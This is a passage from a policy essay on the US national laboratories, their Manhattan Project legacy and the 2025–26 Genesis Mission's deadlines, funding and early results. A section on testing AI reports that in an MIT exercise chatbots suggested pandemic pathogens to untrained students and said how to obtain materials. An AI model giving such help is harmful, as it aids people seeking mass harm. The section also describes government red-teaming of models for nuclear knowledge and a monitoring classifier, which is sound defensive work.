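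Civilian science offers better examples of neglected work. At the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's 2024 hearing, Kaushik said that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration collects about a terabyte of data a day that nobody sees. Fu said that DOE had converted millions of pages of environmental permitting documents into a form that AI developers could use. The hearing record also describes how Oak Ridge was using satellite images to map buildings worldwide and predict their materials, so that emergency teams could compare an area before and after a disaster.

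Such projects depend mainly on preparing data and building specialised tools, so they would not need anything like a wartime budget. Companies also sometimes enter fields that look like public responsibilities, which weakens the case for public funding wherever their products are good enough. Kaushik himself mentioned Nvidia's digital model of the Earth, which he said could run millions of extreme weather simulations, compared with thousands using existing methods.

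### Why contractors run the laboratories

The government began hiring outside institutions for atomic research before the Army took over. In 1941 it created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which used its contracting authority to pay Columbia University to study gaseous diffusion, according to the K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project*. The Army extended the practice, with the University of California running Los Alamos and companies building and operating the production plants. The government owned the sites and paid the bills, while the contractors employed most of the workers.

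This arrangement outlasted the project, although Wellerstein describes how Groves's organisation decayed after the war while Congress argued over its future. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the project's research, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The commission kept the contractors, and its laboratories passed to a new energy research agency in 1975 and to DOE in 1977. Argonne grew out of wartime reactor research at the University of Chicago, which still manages it through a subsidiary. Many of DOE's 17 laboratories were founded later and have no direct wartime roots.

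The contractor model has practical advantages for AI. Turk told the 2023 hearing that it lets the laboratories hire more flexibly than they could if their staff were civil servants, and that Argonne's tie to the university helps it recruit talent. The laboratories are also used to running large teams and working for other federal agencies, and they can handle secret information with help from DOE's intelligence branch.

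Kaushik quoted China's 13th five-year plan, which named Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as examples of research bases with national missions and called for similar institutions. The foreword to DOE's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), calls the wartime project the "organizational model" for American big science. That is the department's view of its own past, but the laboratories' long record with accelerators and supercomputers supports it. This record shows that they can build and run large shared facilities, though it is weaker evidence that they can compete in a fast-moving commercial field.

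### Testing AI for dangerous knowledge

The laboratories' nuclear expertise gives them an advantage in testing whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear bomb would work, because the tester needs to know the right answer, which is often secret. Fu told the 2024 hearing that the National Nuclear Security Administration paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological specialists to probe AI models and compare their capabilities. This work began before President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

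In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a classifier they had developed together, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The government contributed its knowledge of what is dangerous, which did not require DOE to train a rival to Claude. Anthropic built the classifier into its own monitoring.

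DOE's advantage shrinks outside nuclear subjects. In 2023 Manchin cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training, and told them how to obtain the materials. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer then at Georgetown University, replied that getting from a genetic sequence to large-scale harm involves a lot of biology. Evaluators would need specialists in diseases and laboratory methods to determine which steps in that process AI makes easier. DOE has some, but Turk acknowledged that other agencies already had many biodefence programmes.

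Nuclear experience helps even less in finding out whether a model will pursue goals its developers never intended. General capability is also difficult to measure, and Fu called the amount of computing used in training an "imperfect" guide to it.

In 2024 DOE was negotiating an agreement to share its expertise with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested models. This division of labour was sensible because weapons specialists can lead on nuclear risks and advise on related ones, while another agency brings together evidence from all fields.

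### Espionage and openness

The laboratories' weapons work also makes them a target for spies. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the senior Republican on the committee, raised this at both hearings. He cited *The Los Alamos Club*, a 2022 report by the private intelligence firm Strider Technologies. He said that China targeted more than 160 of its nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, and that they helped advance Chinese military technology after returning home. He added that over 4,000 Chinese nationals who were not US residents still worked at the national laboratories in 2021.

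In his opening statement at a 2023 hearing, Barrasso said China had "targeted" these researchers. Later in the hearing, according to Rev's transcript, he made the stronger claim that 162 of them "actually stole sensitive research material". Recruiting a scientist who takes home years of experience can harm the United States even if nothing is stolen, and it calls for different safeguards than theft does.

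Barrasso's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Congress had ordered a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, and DOE hired MITRE, a government contractor, to carry it out. Barrasso said that MITRE delivered an unclassified report in April 2023, and that the Energy Secretary then classified it and refused to release it. The report may contain details that would help spies, but withholding it left the public unable to judge whether the laboratories' defences were adequate.

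Turk answered in 2023 that DOE bars members of foreign talent-recruitment programmes from working at its laboratories. It also annually updates a list of sensitive technologies that includes AI, and has counterintelligence staff covering every laboratory. He also argued for remaining open to foreign talent, because more than 90 per cent of the top foreign students who earn AI doctorates in the United States are still in the country five years later. Barrasso replied that his concern was the other 10 per cent.

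Puglisi supported stricter reporting rules and said existing laws were not strong enough. She argued that American defences were designed to catch Soviet intelligence officers seeking military secrets, whereas China also pursues early research and practical know-how. But she warned that both shutting out foreign scientists and doing nothing would benefit China. The evidence supports her position better than it supports a ban. Stevens noted that over 60 per cent of computer science graduate students in the United States were born abroad, so a broad exclusion would deprive the laboratories of many of the people an AI programme needs.

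Theft could matter more in AI than it did with the bomb. Spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union valuable designs, but it still needed about 600,000 people to build its own weapon, by estimates Wellerstein cites. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a thief with enough computers could start using a copy almost at once. Partnerships between laboratories and companies add to the risk. FASST would have relied heavily on them, and Kaushik said in 2024 that federal research-security policies did not adequately cover them.

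### Contamination around St. Louis

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, raised a different legacy at both hearings. Plants in the St. Louis area processed uranium for the wartime project and the nuclear programme that followed, and radioactive waste reached nearby soil and water. In 2023 he pressed Turk about Jana Elementary School, which had closed after private tests found contamination there. The Army Corps of Engineers had said for months that there was none near the school, according to Hawley, but had just reported removing 301 truckloads of radioactive soil from the bank of a nearby creek.

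Turk said that the Corps, which by then had legal authority over the clean-up, had to decide on further testing. Hawley replied that the Corps had said it was up to DOE, which left nobody to do the work. When he asked about Weldon Spring, which was DOE's own responsibility, Turk could not say when the clean-up would be complete. Hawley also said that documents obtained by residents showed that officials had known of serious contamination since the 1950s and had misled the public. He dated the problem to 1949, which places much of the blame on the Atomic Energy Commission and later agencies.

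At the 2024 hearing he applied the argument to Oak Ridge, another contaminated site, and urged the House to pass a compensation bill that had won 69 votes in the Senate. Congress extended federal compensation to affected parts of Missouri and Tennessee in July 2025, nearly 80 years after the Manhattan Project ended.

AI computing produces no comparable waste, and it affects local communities mainly through its demand for land, water and electricity. Oversight is a closer parallel. Groves could move quickly partly because Congress did not know what he was building, and secrecy later helped officials hide contamination from nearby residents. An AI programme with classified models and secret test results would need outside inspectors cleared to see them.

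## The Genesis Mission: the same argument put into practice

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme to speed up research with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The programme includes most of what FASST proposed and repeats its wartime comparison. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared it to the Apollo programme, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). FASST never got beyond planning, so Genesis is the closest thing to a trial of the idea, though with less money than FASST's backers wanted.

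### The order and its deadlines

The order directed DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, datasets, foundation models and robotic laboratories. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, would run on it. An agent might propose new materials, test them in simulation and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory.

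Authority is split between the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who provides "general leadership" and coordinates the agencies, and Wright, who is responsible for the work inside DOE. Neither has anything like General Groves's single command, because Wright cannot direct another agency's budget and Kratsios has no laboratories. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the mission from day to day. McKenzie (2025) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that a reorganisation in the same month put Gil in charge of the Office of Science and four other offices, including a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum.

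The order set these deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

| Due | Task | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges | DOE chose 26 |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing | Internal task |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose first data and models, and plan how to add more | Internal task |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Internal task |
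| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on one challenge | Platform unveiled, demonstration unconfirmed |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president | Internal task |

DOE clearly completed the list of challenges, because on 17 March it invited proposals for work on them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether DOE met most of the other deadlines, because the order does not require it to publish the results.

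The August deadline mattered most, but it only required DOE to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version, and only if it had the money. As the date approached, an official promised to deliver the mission's goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, counts the unveiling of the platform among the first year's achievements. Unveiling the platform does not show that it helped to solve one of the 26 challenges, so the deadline cannot be counted as met.

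### How much of the money is new

In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Little of this money can be shown to be new. Agencies can commit only what Congress has given them or may give them later. The largest known share was over $1.3 billion that the Defense Department said it was on track to provide from its 2027 budget, which Congress had not yet passed. The department said it was also on track to provide over $200 million from its 2026 budget. NASA's administrator estimated a contribution of over $100 million across several years. These figures come from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Kratsios said that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

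DOE made its own awards in three main rounds:

- **December 2025:** $320 million, mostly for the national laboratories, as Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported.
- **July 2026:** over $250 million for 278 projects.
- **October 2026:** $159 million for 12 larger projects. Six smaller awards came with them, and the first-year total reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

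Some of the December money went to work that predated the mission. Lockwood lists $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running programme in scientific computing, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego. He concludes that DOE "recolored" existing funds as Genesis money.

*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supports much of his account. It traces most of the funding for the platform and the challenges to DOE's regular budget and the laboratories' discretionary research funds. The clearest exception, though it predates the mission, is the tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear security agency.

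The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 funding for the new AI and quantum office, partly to buy AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Congress had not passed a final budget when Wilkinson interviewed Gil that month, and he told her, "We are limited by funding."

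### Companies and computers

By November 2026, companies had promised $2.5 billion, up from about $800 million in July. Much of this is computing time, access to models, and tokens, which are the units AI companies use for billing. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Companies can value such gifts at retail prices, which may be well above what they cost to provide, so the total is not comparable with a government appropriation.

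In return for their contributions, members of the mission's consortium, which had grown to about 70 organisations by November, gain access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities. They also hope for future revenue, according to Host (2026) in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. By early July at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums of understanding with DOE. These memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate and do not bind a company to deliver a set amount of computing.

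Lockwood lists three supercomputers under the Genesis name: Lux at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. Writing after the March call for proposals, he still described all three as planned. Lux and Equinox would each have about 10,000 GPUs, which he calls modest. Each GPU can perform a little over 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would sustain about 9 AI exaflops, so either machine could complete Stevens's benchmark training run in under four months. That would give DOE the separate training capacity Stevens had asked for.

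### Compared with FASST and the exascale project

| | FASST | Exascale Computing Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yearly counts of models, users and computing power | Applications 50 times faster | Double scientific productivity within a decade |
| Legal basis | A bill that lapsed | Existing powers, then an act | Executive order |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year, never provided | About $260 million a year, plus the machines | About $730 million in DOE awards in the first year |
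| Models | Mainly the laboratories | Simulation software | Laboratories, universities and companies |
| Management | A formal project, as Stevens advised | One project with shared milestones | A shared platform and 297 projects |

Genesis aims to double scientific productivity in ten years, which means growth of about 7 per cent a year, but scientific productivity has no agreed unit. Counting papers would be a poor measure, since AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain discoveries. Reviewers could test the exascale project's speed-ups, but to judge in 2035 whether Genesis had reached its goal, they would need DOE to choose a measure and record a starting value now.

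Some of the 26 challenges are much better defined than others. One is to develop nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Another is to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 per cent. Others, such as unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos", have no obvious end point. IFP objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26, and advises DOE to choose a handful with measurable outcomes. The department's call for proposals added to the problem by listing 21 priority areas that only partly matched the challenges. Choosing fewer would be politically difficult, because each laboratory has members of Congress who want it to benefit.

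The executive order allowed DOE to start without waiting for a bill, as it had with the exascale project. But the order could not supply money, and a later president can revoke it, which is a serious weakness in a programme meant to last until 2035. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

The three rounds of DOE awards for Genesis total less than a third of FASST's proposed annual budget, and some will be paid out over several years. The Senate's draft funding for 2027 is about a fifth of that budget but well above the exascale project's yearly average. DOE could therefore run a programme the size of the exascale project with that funding, provided it gave up trying to cover everything.

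Genesis relies more on outside developers than FASST would have. Argonne received $30 million to lead a consortium on scientific models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and others offer access to their own models. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reported that DOE also sought ideas in August 2026 for building open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

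This mixture is more sensible than a plan to compete with the companies in every area. IFP argues that commercial language models alone will not meet the challenges, many of which will need specialised models, but also that DOE should ask what each new model would add. A model that researchers can inspect, keep and run on their own machines would add something even if a commercial one scored slightly higher.

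Genesis differs most from the exascale project in its management. The largest July award, for AI and nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years, about a fifth of that round's funding. The other 277 awards averaged less than $1 million each. According to Lockwood, the smaller Phase I grants last only six to nine months, long enough to show that an idea has promise. The larger Phase II grants run for years and require a laboratory, a company and a university or other nonprofit to work together.

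Small grants let DOE test many ideas cheaply and drop the failures, which suits a fast-moving field better than a seven-year plan. But the grants do little to make teams build on each other's work, and the executive order does not require it, as the exascale project's rules did. A few projects could still bring teams together. For example, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads one that will develop a shared system for designing and running particle accelerators at several laboratories.

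### The dispute over research budgets

Because Genesis began without its own appropriation, researchers soon suspected that DOE was paying for it out of their grants. Lockwood understood that the $293 million DOE offered in March came from other programmes' research budgets, and that those programmes then had to compete to win it back. Nuclear physicists wrote in a petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, that DOE had told them to expect most of their 2026 research budgets to be cut by a third. They thought the likely causes were the lack of dedicated money for Genesis and the department's reading of an instruction from Congress to prioritise running its facilities.

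Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Grants can shrink while the Office of Science's total budget holds steady, as the nuclear physicists described, because much of the money pays for buildings and machines. The budget was $8.24 billion in 2025, and the administration proposed cutting it to $7.09 billion for 2026, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress kept it above $8 billion. In high energy physics, which studies fundamental particles, research received 35 per cent of the $1.235 billion budget for 2026, and the rest went to operating facilities and building new ones, according to Rameika and Mantica (2026).

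Some estimates of the diversion are too high. Granted AI's *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, a post on a website for grant applicants, claims that DOE reallocated nearly 10 per cent of an $8.4 billion budget, or about $840 million. The March call amounted to 3.5 per cent, and adding the whole December package raises the total to only about 7 per cent. Part of that package also stayed with programmes that already had the money, so it was relabelled rather than diverted.

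Even so, the critics have the better case. If the total is roughly fixed and most Genesis awards come out of it, other work must receive less. Gil could fairly reply that the money still pays for science and that physicists can compete for it. Some have won money back, and the October awards include a project led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the forces that bind atomic nuclei. But the new grants favour AI methods and all but require a company as partner, and a nine-month award cannot support a doctoral student to the end of a degree. Physicists whose work needs neither AI nor a company are worse off even if the field's total funding recovers.

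The administration's request for 2027 would make the shift much larger. While seeking the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum technology, it proposed these changes to fundamental research, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), which lobbies for research universities:

| Programme | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic energy sciences | $930 million | $574 million | −38% |
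| High energy physics | $431 million | $284 million | −34% |
| Nuclear physics | $210 million | $148 million | −30% |
| Advanced computing research | $160 million | $110 million | −31% |

The computing cut is the oddest because it covers applied mathematics and computer science, which the mission's own tools depend on. These are proposals, and Congress has already refused the new office's $1.2 billion, but they still weaken Gil's denial because they show that the administration was willing to shrink ordinary research while expanding AI. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, said that Genesis should be part of a wider federal research effort and not a substitute for other agencies' work, Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reported.

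### Results so far

The first year's firm achievements are organisational. DOE chose its challenges, unveiled a platform, signed up partners and selected 297 projects quickly by federal standards. The July awards involve 342 institutions, including 16 of the 17 national laboratories, 157 companies and 142 universities.

Scientific results will take longer. A nine-month project that began after the July announcement will not finish until spring 2027. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but DOE's account of the projects describes work they have yet to do. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for instance, will build a digital replica of its experimental fusion machine, and a team in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. The RNA target is useful because anyone can check it later by counting the structures.

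The $5 billion from agencies, the $2.5 billion from companies and the 2027 supercomputer money are also just announcements until the money is spent or the computing is delivered. The same is true of a $1 billion partnership with Japan, which Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, dates to June, and a $215 million push to make quantum computers useful to scientists by 2028.

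Data preparation illustrates the gap between promise and delivery. At the launch, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that the large, organised datasets AI needs "already exist" at the laboratories. A year later Gil told Wilkinson that making DOE's data ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort", as Stevens and Gleason had warned.

Even a real breakthrough will be hard to attribute to the programme. The 26 challenges draw largely on projects that the laboratories were already running, and a fusion or materials team might have made the same discovery under its old grant. DOE turned away many applicants, so it could test whether the programme made a difference by comparing the later work of teams that narrowly won funding with that of teams that narrowly missed it. It would need to start collecting this evidence before the first grants run out.
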